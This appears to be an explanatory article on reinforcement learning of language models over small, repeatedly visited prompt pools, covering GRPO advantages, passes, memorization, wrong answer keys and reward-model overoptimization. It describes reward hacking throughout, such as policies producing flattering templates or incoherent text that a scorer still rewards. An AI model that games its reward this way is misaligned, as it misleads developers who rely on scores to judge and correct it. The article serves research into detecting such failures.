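# Reward exploitation when a model trains repeatedly on a small set of prompts

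## What happens when a model trains on the same prompts again and again?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, receives a score for each, and changes so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Developers use it after a model has learned from large amounts of text, to make the model better at mathematics, code or conversation. The model trains on a list of prompts (problems, questions or requests) with no example answers to copy. The list may hold only a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, and training can go through it dozens of times, with the model writing new answers each time. This repetition may keep improving the model, but it may also teach it the answers to those particular prompts, or give it more chances to find answers that score well without being good. Researchers call this last outcome *reward exploitation*, or reward hacking.

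The *prompt pool* is the set of distinct prompts used in training, and a *pass* (or epoch) is one full round through it. A *visit* is one occasion when the current model samples answers to a prompt. Each sampled answer, together with any reasoning before it, is a *rollout*. The *policy* is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

### One training step

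Each training step begins with a batch of prompts. The runs in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used about 17,000 mathematics problems. Every step drew 128 prompts, and the current model wrote eight answers, called rollouts, to each, for a total of 1,024. A scorer then gives each rollout a number, the *training reward*. For mathematics, the scorer is usually a short program. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave 1 to a final answer that matched the known solution and 0 to any other.

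The algorithm next turns rewards into *advantages*, which set how strongly each rollout will count and in which direction. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common choice, compares a rollout only with the other rollouts for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i and G is the number of rollouts in the group. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two right answers and lowers the probability of the tokens in the six wrong ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.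 *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) aims to reduce this waste.

Dividing by the standard deviation biases training towards prompts that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For example, a lone right answer among eight gets an advantage of about 2.65, while a right answer in a group split four and four gets 1. Baroian and Berger (2026), in *Prompt Replay*, subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO does the same, and Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, found this variant in six of seven open-source training frameworks.

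Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores matters more when the scorer is a learned model with a continuous scale, because such scores almost never tie. Eight answers of nearly equal quality still yield advantages of ordinary size, and the update still reinforces whatever feature raised the score slightly. A prompt therefore almost always keeps contributing to the update, whereas with a right-or-wrong checker it drops out once the policy solves it every time.

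Many runs also penalize the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty uses the *KL distance*, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, taken over answers that the policy now writes. It is zero if the two models agree, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely have produced. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the training objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL distance, so a larger β penalizes the same move more heavily. In practice β is often small. Tan and colleagues set it to 0.001, and Pan reports that TRL, one of the seven frameworks, sets it to zero by default.

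### Where the reward comes from

The reward can come from a model of human preferences (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback), from an AI judge (RLAIF), or from an automatic checker (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a family of open models using all three kinds of scorer. Rules checked correctness and format. Another language model graded answers against a reference answer. A reward model trained on human preference data scored responses to open-ended requests, which have no reference answer.

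Well-designed rules need a correct answer key to provide the high precision and protection against reward hacking that the Qwen team credits them with. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on a set of 1,209 mathematics problems, one of which asks for a wind speed equal to the cube root of 2,048. The true value is about 12.70, but the key gives 12.8. Before any reinforcement learning, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 samples and 12.8, the answer that a checker following the key rewards, in 6.3%.

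Because of errors like these, researchers keep a second score, the *independent reward*. It is a more trusted measure of quality, such as careful human grading, that training never optimizes. Some papers call it the gold reward.

### Three kinds of repetition

A prompt can "repeat" in a run in several ways, and papers use the words reuse and replay for more than one of them.

Sampling 64 answers per visit to a prompt instead of eight gives a steadier estimate of the group's mean reward and a better chance of catching a rare success, but all 64 still come from the same policy.

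Sampling is slow, so a run may make several updates from each batch of answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues made eight gradient updates per round of sampling, so the later updates used answers from a policy several updates old. GRPO limits the harm from this by clipping, which stops an answer from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion in the rewarded direction (20% in the runs of Tan and colleagues).

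The repetition that matters here occurs when a prompt returns after the model has trained on other prompts, and the current policy generates new answers to it. Baroian and Berger's method stores prompts for reuse and discards the old answers. Methods that store whole answers train the policy on answers from an earlier, usually weaker, version of itself.

Eight hundred answers to one prompt can come from a single visit with 800 rollouts or from 100 visits with eight. The single visit produces one update, based on all 800 answers. With 100 visits, each later group of eight comes from a policy that the earlier visits have already changed. A phrase that earned slightly more reward on the tenth visit appears more often on the eleventh, where it is rewarded again. This compounding can lead the policy to answers that the starting model would almost never have written, whether correct proofs or empty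 flattery. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) varied rollouts per problem and the number of successive updates separately, and concluded that the two are not interchangeable.

Repetition has a different effect in supervised fine-tuning, the older method in which a model imitates written examples. Each prompt comes with a fixed target answer, and every pass raises the probability of all the answer's tokens equally, so the model memorizes the answers. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that after 32 passes over 1,600 worked solutions, a 7-billion-parameter model predicted essentially every token of its training answers. Surprisingly, it also did far better on new problems than a model that had seen 51,200 solutions once, scoring 39% against 17%. The paper leaves the reason as an open problem.

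That result does not transfer directly to reinforcement learning, where each visit to a prompt gives the policy a score for its own output, not a text to copy. The policy can still memorize an answer, but it has to produce that answer first. Unlike a model trained on fixed targets, it can also find outputs that nobody writing training examples would have included, such as a format that the checker misreads.

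### How many visits does a prompt get?

The average number of visits per prompt is the batch size times the number of steps, divided by the size of the pool. A batch of 128 prompts for 600 steps gives 76,800 visits, so each prompt comes up once in a pool of 76,800 and 100 times in a pool of 768. With eight rollouts per visit, the policy writes 800 answers to each prompt in the smaller pool. Both runs sample 614,400 answers and make the same number of updates, so they would use about the same amount of compute.

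Zong, Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training*, express the same accounting as a budget equal to passes times prompts times rollouts per visit. Tan and colleagues fix the total amount of data and call the number of repetitions the reuse factor.

The number of times a model sees each prompt varies widely between runs. The Qwen3-4B run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* used the checkpoint from step 460, after about three and a half visits per prompt. *TRACE* (2026), which trained an agent for causal exploration, went through its 4,472 prompts about twice in 300 steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues followed one run on their 1,209 problems for 2,000 steps of 128 prompts, or about 212 visits per problem, and also trained on a single problem. The reasoning stage of Qwen3 used 3,995 problems, and the largest model trained for 170 steps. That would be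 five or six passes at 128 prompts a step, or about 44 at 1,024, so pool size alone is a poor measure of how often a model sees each prompt.

Not every run repeats its prompts many times. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describes one or two passes over the prompts as common practice, and two of the runs above roughly fit that description. A prompt gets a hundred visits when the pool is small and the run is long. Some prompts can also repeat more often than the average for their run. For example, Baroian and Berger's sampler favours prompts of medium difficulty and may bring one back up to 15 times beyond its ordinary turns.

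Prompt pools are small for several reasons. The most obvious is cost, because every prompt for a checker needs a verified answer or a working set of tests, and *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes such collections as expensive to extend. Many worthwhile tasks also have no checkable answer. The Qwen team also limited its pool by accepting only problems that the model had not seen in its previous training stage and that were as hard as possible while still being learnable. It wanted these problems to cover many subfields.

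Filtering by difficulty then removes many of the remaining prompts. A model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, so developers test each prompt on the model beforehand and discard those it always or never solves. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) reports a measurable gain in average score from doing so. For scientific tasks, *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) sampled eight answers per example and kept the 2,000 examples closest to medium difficulty for each type of task. *AgentOmnia* (2026) ended with 5,000 examples after removing duplicates, faulty grading criteria and the easiest items.

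Xu and colleagues point out that more prompts reach a perfect pass rate as the policy improves. With a right-or-wrong checker, those prompts no longer provide a training signal, so the updates that still change the model come from fewer and fewer prompts. If the policy has mastered half of a pool of 768, for example, the whole signal comes from the other 384.

### The prompt gap and the reward gap

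Suppose that training reward has climbed to 0.95 after 100 visits. That number alone could mean that the model has improved, that it has memorized 768 answers, or that it has learned to exploit a faulty scorer. Two subtractions help distinguish these possibilities.

The **prompt gap** is the training reward on the pool minus the training reward on held-out prompts, which the policy has never trained on. The **reward gap** is the training reward minus the independent reward, with both measured on the same prompts and put on a common scale.

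A policy trained repeatedly on a pool of math problems with a correct answer key might score 0.95 on the pool and 0.60 on new problems of the same difficulty, a prompt gap of 0.35. If human graders who mark its final answers on the pool agree with the key, the reward gap is zero and the reward is sound. The policy has learned *memorized answers*, which are responses that score well on one prompt and do not transfer to others.

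Now suppose a policy trains on a pool of advice questions with a reward model that overrates long, confident replies. The policy scores 0.90 on the pool and 0.89 on new questions, a prompt gap of 0.01. Human graders, using the same scale, give the replies to the pool 0.55, so the reward gap is 0.35. This gap comes from a *high-reward template*, a pattern of response that scores well on many prompts whatever its quality. Because the template works almost as well on new questions, a developer who watches only held-out training reward would think this run healthier than the other one. If training reward keeps rising while independent reward falls, the run has reached *overoptimization*.

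Held-out prompts must come from the same source as the training prompts and pass the same difficulty filter, or the prompt gap will partly reflect a difference in difficulty. Tan and colleagues held out 500 problems from the training distribution, and Cheng and colleagues held out 300 for each of their two difficulty levels. The reward gap requires a reliable independent reward, which is usually harder to get than suitable held-out prompts.

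*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports an example of the first gap. The policy wrote programs in Dafny, a language whose compiler can prove that code meets its specification, and earned reward in stages, first for code that built and then for code that verified. Average reward was lower on held-out tasks than on training tasks, a pattern consistent with overfitting. The paper also cautions that verifier rewards alone do not establish better verification ability. Comparing training and held-out tasks cannot settle whether that ability improved, because the same staged reward scored both.

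## How many passes help before the model memorizes the pool?

When an automatic checker has a correct answer key, the policy has few ways to earn reward without answering correctly, so damage in a long training run most likely comes from repetition. For Qwen models on mathematics, 25 passes over a pool work about as well as one pass over 25 times as many problems, and some runs keep improving on test problems after hundreds of passes. A Llama model can fit a pool of eight problems within about 55 training steps but learn much less from them. Most of the difference between the models seems to come from what each could already do before reinforcement learning.

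### Repeats in place of new problems

The most direct test holds the amount of training fixed and changes how much of it is repetition. Tan and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5 models and GRPO. They set a total number of visits, drew a random subset of their mathematics problems for each run, and repeated the subset until it filled the total:

$$D_{\text{unique}} \times \tau = D_{\text{total}}$$

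Here D_unique is the pool size and τ is the reuse factor, the number of passes. With 50,000 total visits, for example, a factor of 25 gives a pool of 2,000 problems and a factor of 100 gives a pool of 500. Every run makes the same number of updates, so a difference in final score cannot come from a longer run.

The share of held-out problems that the model got wrong did not rise significantly at up to 25 repeats, for either base or instruction-tuned models. At 100 repeats the runs clearly overfit, so the limit for this set-up lies somewhere between 25 and 100. In the paper's main experiments, repeat runs of the same Qwen model typically differed by about one percentage point, so a smaller increase in errors could have gone unnoticed.

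When the total amount of training is fixed, more passes mean fewer distinct problems, so the run with 100 repeats may have suffered from too many passes, too narrow a pool, or both. Tan and colleagues sorted each subset from easy to hard and kept that order on every pass. Shuffling the problems could also change how many passes help.

### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model with extra mathematical pre-training, on a single problem. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem, and the model wrote eight answers to each copy. All 1,024 answers in a step came from the same policy, so each step amounts to one visit to the problem with a very large number of rollouts.

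Training on a single problem raised accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on the full pool of 1,209 problems also gave 73.6%. Across six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with the single problem and to 35.9% with the full pool.

That result came from a geometry problem. The wind-speed problem with the slightly wrong key of 12.8 did almost as well, and the paper follows its run in more detail:

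| Training step | MATH500 responses with a boxed final answer | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% |
| 1,300 | 96.6% | 72.2% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% |

Accuracy on the training problem came close to 100% before step 100, but test accuracy kept rising slowly. Wang, Yang and colleagues call this *post-saturation generalization*. After about 1,400 steps and more than 1.4 million answers to the same problem, the model's responses to it began to become incoherent. By step 1,860, they mixed the correct calculation with fragments of code and several languages. The checker graded only the final answer, so these responses still earned full reward. The same model still wrote readable solutions to test problems.

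When all eight answers are right, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so the reward no longer changes the policy. The policy probably keeps changing after it solves its only problem because of an *entropy bonus*, a small term in the training objective that favours more varied output. The variation occasionally produces a wrong answer. One wrong answer among eight gets an advantage of about −2.65, while the seven right ones get about 0.38 each, so the update pushes strongly against whatever variation caused the error. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that the training problem then serves as a check on exploration, because the policy can try new styles of reasoning as long as they still solve it. They leave a rigorous test of this idea to later work, but without the bonus the policy improved little after step 150. Adding the bonus raised the average score by 2.3 points, and sampling at a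 higher temperature, which makes the output more random, added another 0.8.

### How much of the gain is formatting?

Before training, the model put a final answer in the required box in only about 60% of its MATH500 responses. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning to present an answer that the checker can read.

To measure this, Wang, Yang and colleagues replaced the correctness reward with a reward for any readable final answer, right or wrong. Training on the wind-speed problem with this format reward raised MATH500 accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% for the correctness reward. That is a gain of 29.4 points rather than 36.8, or about four-fifths as much. Averaged over six benchmarks, the gain was 11.6 points rather than 17.4, or two-thirds as much. Training on the full pool with the format reward gave a similar 65.0% on MATH500, so much of the full pool's gain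 also came from format.

Much of the format reward's benefit may have come from the model learning to finish its solutions rather than to box its answers. About 40% of the untrained model's responses ended in repeated text, which can prevent it from reaching an answer. Few responses contained a correct answer that the model had forgotten to box. A second language model searched them for a correct answer anywhere in the text and found one in 35.8%, almost exactly the official score.

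Placing the wind-speed problem and a solution in the prompt produced a good part of the gain without any training. MATH500 accuracy rose to 59.0%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached after training on the problem. A single problem could raise accuracy this much largely because the model already had most of the ability the test measures.

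The remaining gain of seven points on MATH500, and nearly six on average, is better evidence of improved reasoning, but its size depends on the training problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained the model on each of 14 problems separately. Twelve problems produced regular rewards, and the model's best MATH500 scores after training on them ranged from 64.0% to 74.4%. Training on the weakest of the twelve did no better than training with the format reward. The other two problems, one with a wrong answer key and one that was too hard, almost never produced a reward and led to scores of 54.0% and 45.0%.

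### Eight problems and two model families

A hand-picked problem and a mathematics-trained model are favourable conditions. Rahman, Shen and colleagues relaxed both in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), comparing Qwen and Llama models on pools of 8 to 2,048 prompts drawn at random across levels of difficulty. For each model, they kept only problems that it both solved and failed at least once in 16 attempts. In the smallest pool, each of the eight problems appeared eight times in every batch of 64.

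Their main measure is the *saturation step*, the first step at which training reward comes close to its maximum for the run:

$$t_{\text{sat}} = \min\{\,t \le T-50 \;:\; \bar r_t \ge 0.99\,\bar r_{\max}\,\}$$

T is the number of steps in the run, r̄_t is the mean training reward at step t, and r̄_max is the highest mean reward in the run. The search leaves out the last 50 steps to avoid end-of-training effects. Because the threshold is relative to r̄_max, a run that levels off at a reward of 0.6 also saturates. The saturation step therefore marks when the policy's reward on its pool stops rising, which could happen because the policy has learned to solve the problems, has memorized them, or can't improve further.

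With eight mathematics problems, Rahman and colleagues obtained these results, with gains in percentage points:

| Model | Saturation step | MATH500 gain up to saturation | Further MATH500 gain | Gain on hard science questions up to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 | 3.9 |

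The further gain is the best later score minus the score at saturation, so it cannot be negative. The −1.9 for Llama is either a mistake or the result of a different calculation, and it is not evidence of later improvement.

All three models learned something from eight problems. The Llama model reached its maximum reward much sooner than the other two and gained only about a third as much on MATH500. Rahman and colleagues describe this as memorization with little meaningful learning. Their other experiments support the claim of memorization, but a gain of 10.8 points seems too large to call little meaningful learning.

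They also compared each small run with a run on 2,048 problems at the same step. When the eight-problem runs saturated, the larger runs scored lower on the mathematics tests, by 1.1 points for Qwen2.5-Math, 0.5 for the general Qwen model and 0.9 for Llama. Up to that point, the models had learned about as much from repeated problems as from new ones. A small pool becomes a disadvantage later, when the model can learn nothing more from it but a larger pool still has unsolved problems. Even then, pool size hardly affected how well Qwen models trained on mathematics or science did on tests in the same subject. Llama needed at least 512 problems for substantial gains.

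### Fitting wrong answers

Wrong labels help separate problem-solving from memorization because sound reasoning should not lead to them. In pools of 2,048 prompts, Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 90% of the correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer to each prompt.

In most of the runs, training reward was lower when more labels were wrong. But for Llama on mathematics, it rose almost identically regardless of the share of wrong labels, so the model fitted wrong answers nearly as fast as correct ones. Its test performance got worse once half the labels were wrong. Qwen models on mathematics and science kept their gains with up to 70% wrong labels.

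The model already gave these wrong answers often, so they were easy to reach. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested wrong answers on the wind-speed problem. When they changed the key to 4, which the untrained model sometimes answered, the policy learned to give that answer and its best MATH500 score was 57.0%. When they changed it to a large arbitrary number, the policy never learned it and scored 64.4%, close to the result of the format reward. A wrong label probably does more harm when the model can produce it, because the update then reinforces the faulty reasoning before the answer.

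Memorization can also occur when the answer key is correct. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the reasoning in each response supported its final answer. During training on eight mathematics problems, Llama's correct responses passed this test much less often than Qwen's. For example, a response might derive 14, then state the correct answer of 18 and earn full reward. Llama's responses were also more varied in meaning than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration does not explain its fast saturation. A policy can vary its reasoning across responses and still give the same memorized answer.

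Rahman and colleagues then tested whether they could change this behaviour before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, either with full reasoning or with final solutions only. After fine-tuning on full reasoning, the model took longer to saturate on eight problems and improved more on the tests. Fine-tuning on final solutions did not have this effect. Further pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematics strengthened the benefit, but only when combined with fine-tuning on full reasoning. The tendency to memorize a tiny pool is therefore not fixed by the pool or by the Llama family. Better-supported reasoning may not be the only cause of the change, because the fine-tuning also exposed the model to much longer solutions.

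### Why 100 passes did harm in one experiment and not in others

Tan and colleagues found overfitting at 100 repeats. The one-problem runs lasted well over 1,000 steps, and the eight-problem Qwen runs took up to about 300 steps to saturate, with no evident drop in test performance. Several differences between these set-ups probably contribute to the different results, but none of the papers varied them one at a time.

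The papers scored their runs differently. Tan and colleagues compared test performance at the end of training. Wang, Yang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and usually reported the version with the best average on the test benchmarks, so those scores don't show any decline after the peak. They treated unreadable output on the training problem as the sign of overfitting, and it appeared while test scores were still high.

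The results for the pool of 1,209 problems fit the limit that Tan and colleagues found surprisingly well. Test scores improved little after step 1,000, when each problem had received about 106 visits, and began to drop before training accuracy had levelled off. The finding that one problem can match 1,209 therefore comes from comparing two heavily repeated runs. A pool of 7,500 problems did slightly better than either, reaching an average of 36.7% at step 2,000, after only about 34 passes.

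The tests also required different skills. Training on a single problem can teach a model to finish its solution and box the answer, which accounted for most of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's gain on MATH500. Tan and colleagues tested on problems from the same source as their training pool, and their 7-billion-parameter base model solved only about a third of them after training. A narrow pool may leave out methods that the model needs for a test that hard.

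Luck on hard problems is another plausible cause of memorized answers, though these experiments do not isolate it. The untrained model could already do every step of the wind-speed problem except the final cube root, so it had little need to guess. But a pool of several hundred problems includes some that the policy rarely solves. If one rollout in eight reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, the update strongly reinforces the whole response. Each additional pass gives the policy another chance to succeed this way.

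The number of passes alone is a poor threshold. Twenty-five passes is a cautious limit for Qwen models on a varied pool of mathematics problems, but Llama had nothing more to learn from a pool of eight problems after 55 steps.

### Why gains after saturation differ

Wang, Yang and colleagues reported that the average score rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 for the wind-speed problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 for the geometry problem. Rahman and colleagues found a gain of at most 1.5 points on MATH500 after saturation for their small Qwen models. Whether a developer should stop at saturation depends partly on which result is more typical.

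Some of the disagreement arises because gains are counted from saturation, which comes at different steps in different experiments. The same model saturated on one easy problem before step 100 but took 302 steps on eight problems of mixed difficulty, so any improvement between those points counts as a gain after saturation only in the one-problem experiment. The choice of benchmark also matters. The wind-speed run gained 4.2 points on MATH500 alone between steps 60 and 1,860, which is much closer to Rahman and colleagues' figure than the geometry problem's average gain of 9.9 points.

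The scoring methods may widen the difference. Wang, Yang and colleagues scored MATH500 by taking the model's most probable next token each time, while Rahman and colleagues averaged 16 random samples per problem. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give the answers it already favours. Early in training, this raises the average over random samples even if the most probable answer has not changed, which leaves less to gain later.

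The entropy bonus is probably more important. When Wang, Yang and colleagues removed theirs, progress nearly stopped after saturation. The training objective that Rahman and colleagues give has no such term. They also chose their eight problems at random, whereas the 9.9-point rise came from one of the two most successful of the 14 problems that Wang, Yang and colleagues tried.

How long training keeps helping also depends on the base model. When Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, performance began to decline before step 200 in nearly every run. A Qwen model previously trained on long solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 declined after about 100 steps when trained on one problem, but improved for longer when trained on four or 16. The evidence that performance keeps rising long after saturation therefore comes mainly from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

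Qwen's pre-training data also probably included many of the MATH500 test problems. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue it. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 21.2% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that can complete a question may not be able to produce its answer, but familiarity with a benchmark could make a large improvement easier to elicit.

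### Tasks that the model does not already know

Logic puzzles carry less risk of such familiarity. Wu and colleagues repeated the one-example training experiment on SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of computer-generated puzzle. Training on the full set raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.5% to 42.6% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 0.8% to 21.0%. Training on one or two examples left Qwen's score between 0.8% and 2.4% and Llama's at 0.8%.

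The choice of example partly explains this failure. Wu and colleagues chose one of their examples with the method that Wang, Yang and colleagues had used, but the model never solved it before training, so it provided no training signal. They therefore tried two other puzzles. In 16 attempts at each, Qwen solved the first five times and the second once, while Llama solved the first three times and the second once. Both models learned to solve these puzzles within a few dozen steps and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types.

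This outcome lies between memorization and general improvement, because the policy learned a method that works on new puzzles, but only those of one narrow type. It would make a real gain on new puzzles of that type but almost none on a test that covers all 35 types.

Familiar wording cannot fully explain success on other tests. On the "Operation" puzzles of KOR-Bench, a test designed not to depend on prior knowledge, neither model could complete any question word for word. Training on a single puzzle still raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to as much as 69.2%, compared with 82.4% for the full set. Wu and colleagues conclude that one example works when the model is already capable at the task, as measured by Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. By that account, repetition on a tiny pool mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

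The composition of a small pool matters too. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on computer-generated problems about counting, graphs and positions on a grid. A counting problem might be to find how many numbers from 1 to 100 are even and divisible by 3. They graded difficulty by how many of ten language models solved each problem, then trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 problems that were either all easy or of mixed difficulty.

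The untrained model scored 31.3% on counting. Training on 100 easy problems reduced this to 21.9%, while training on 100 mixed problems raised it to 44.2%. Matching that higher score took 500 easy problems.

Unstable training is a better explanation for the decline in the run on 100 easy problems than memorization from too many passes. Validation reward peaked at step 150 and then fell, while the gradient, which determines the size of each update, spiked to more than 850 times its usual level. The share of correct answers collapsed, whereas a policy that was memorizing its pool would continue to score well on it. The run also lasted 300 steps with a batch of eight, so the model saw each problem only about 24 times if the batch counts prompts, or about three times if it counts sampled answers.

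Larger pools did not always help within the same number of training steps. With 500 mixed counting problems, the score fell to 35.5%, although validation reward was still rising when training ended. The model had seen each problem only a fifth as often as in the pool of 100 and had probably not finished learning from the problems. On the grid problems, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 56.6% with 100 mixed problems and to 55.7% with 500. Bauer and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

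### More updates from the same answers

In all these experiments, the policy generates new answers each time a prompt is repeated. Making several updates from each batch of answers saves time, but it brings training closer to supervised fine-tuning on fixed text.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Count*, studied both kinds of repetition in *on-policy distillation*, where a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token instead of a single reward at the end. In two runs that each sampled 3,840 answers, a student trained on one mathematics prompt scored 44.7% on a set of competition problems, and a student trained on 3,840 prompts scored 46.8%. With a teacher specialized in code, the student's coding score started at 53.3% and ended between 50.0% and 61.4%, depending on which single prompt it trained on.

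One experiment tested the reuse of old answers by making four updates from each batch. The first used the whole batch, and the other three each used a random quarter of its tokens. The student needed 17 new batches for 68 updates, while a run that always used new answers needed 67 batches for 67 updates. Training took 205 minutes with reuse and 591 without it. The mathematics scores were 32.9% with reuse and 32.6% without it, and the score on a coding test was about one point lower with reuse.

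In this comparison, reuse did not reduce accuracy in mathematics, but the amount of reuse was fairly small. The three extra updates together covered only about three-quarters as many tokens as one full pass over the batch. The teacher's feedback may also have offered some protection, because a teacher that scores every token would penalize unreadable text, whereas a checker that scores only the final answer gives such text full reward if the number at the end is right.

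## How far can an imperfect reward be pushed before quality falls?

A reward model learns human preferences from a limited number of examples, so it overrates some bad answers. Training against it usually improves the policy at first and later makes it worse, as the policy produces more of the answers that the reward model overrates. A more accurate reward model allows more improvement before the decline. The decline can begin before a run has finished its first pass through the prompts, so it doesn't require repeated prompts. It is still unknown whether repetition does any harm beyond moving the policy further from its starting point.

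### The gold-reward experiment

Later work builds on measurements by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements cost too much to collect throughout a run, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Next, they trained a policy against one of the smaller models and scored its answers with the gold model, without using the gold scores in training. The gold score is an independent reward that researchers can measure as often as they like.

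Training reward kept rising, while gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues related the gold reward to the KL distance between the policy and the model it started as. With d as the square root of that distance, this formula fitted their reinforcement learning runs:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R(d) is the gain in gold reward over the starting model, on a scale where gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm is natural. A larger α means a faster gain, and a larger β means the gain erodes sooner.

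Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if the longer answer were better in every training comparison, the reward model would learn to favour length and would keep rewarding it after extra words had stopped helping. The further the policy moves, the more of its answers fall where the learned rule no longer holds.

### Where the peak falls

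The gold reward peaks where the slope of the formula is zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The second derivative, −β/d, is negative, so this point is a maximum. Substituting d* into the formula gives a peak gain of βd*. The gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.72) times d*, whatever the values of α and β.

With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

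| d | KL distance | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 (peak) | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

In this example, the policy makes about three-quarters of its maximum gain by a KL distance of 1 and the rest over the next 6.4. The formula can't be exact close to the start, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues point this out but kept the formula because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated less well.

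Without a KL penalty, the KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaks at step 600 would therefore return to its starting quality around step 1,630. A developer who watched only the training reward would see it rise throughout.

### What moves the peak

A larger reward model lowers β and leaves α almost unchanged. If β in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a KL distance of 7.4 to about 20, and the peak gain rises from 1.36 to 1.79. Training the reward model on more comparisons also improves the gold reward, although Gao and colleagues found no formula as simple for this effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

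Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but their gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between training and gold rewards was nearly the same for both. This comparison covers only two sizes of a 2022 model, and Gao and colleagues warn that their scaling laws may not hold for policies capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

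A larger KL penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point but did not change the gold reward at any given distance. Its effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping the run earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, developers can't rely on a KL penalty to make a long run safe, because it won't give them a better policy at the same distance.

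KL distances can also be compared only within one training method. Gao and colleagues found that *best-of-N sampling*, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, reached a given reward at a much smaller KL distance than reinforcement learning did. Some changes to a policy add distance without affecting any reward, and a small, well-chosen change can greatly alter its behaviour.

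### Does the number of passes matter?

The formula contains no term for the prompt pool. If only KL distance matters, and a small-pool run and a large-pool run move away from the starting model at the same speed, both peak at the same step with the same quality. The number of passes would then be the wrong measure for deciding when to stop. Suppose that gold reward peaks at step 600 with 128 prompts per step. That is one pass through a pool of 76,800 prompts or 100 passes through a pool of 768. A limit of ten passes would stop the small-pool run at step 60, long before its peak, and let the large-pool run continue to step 6,000, well past its peak.

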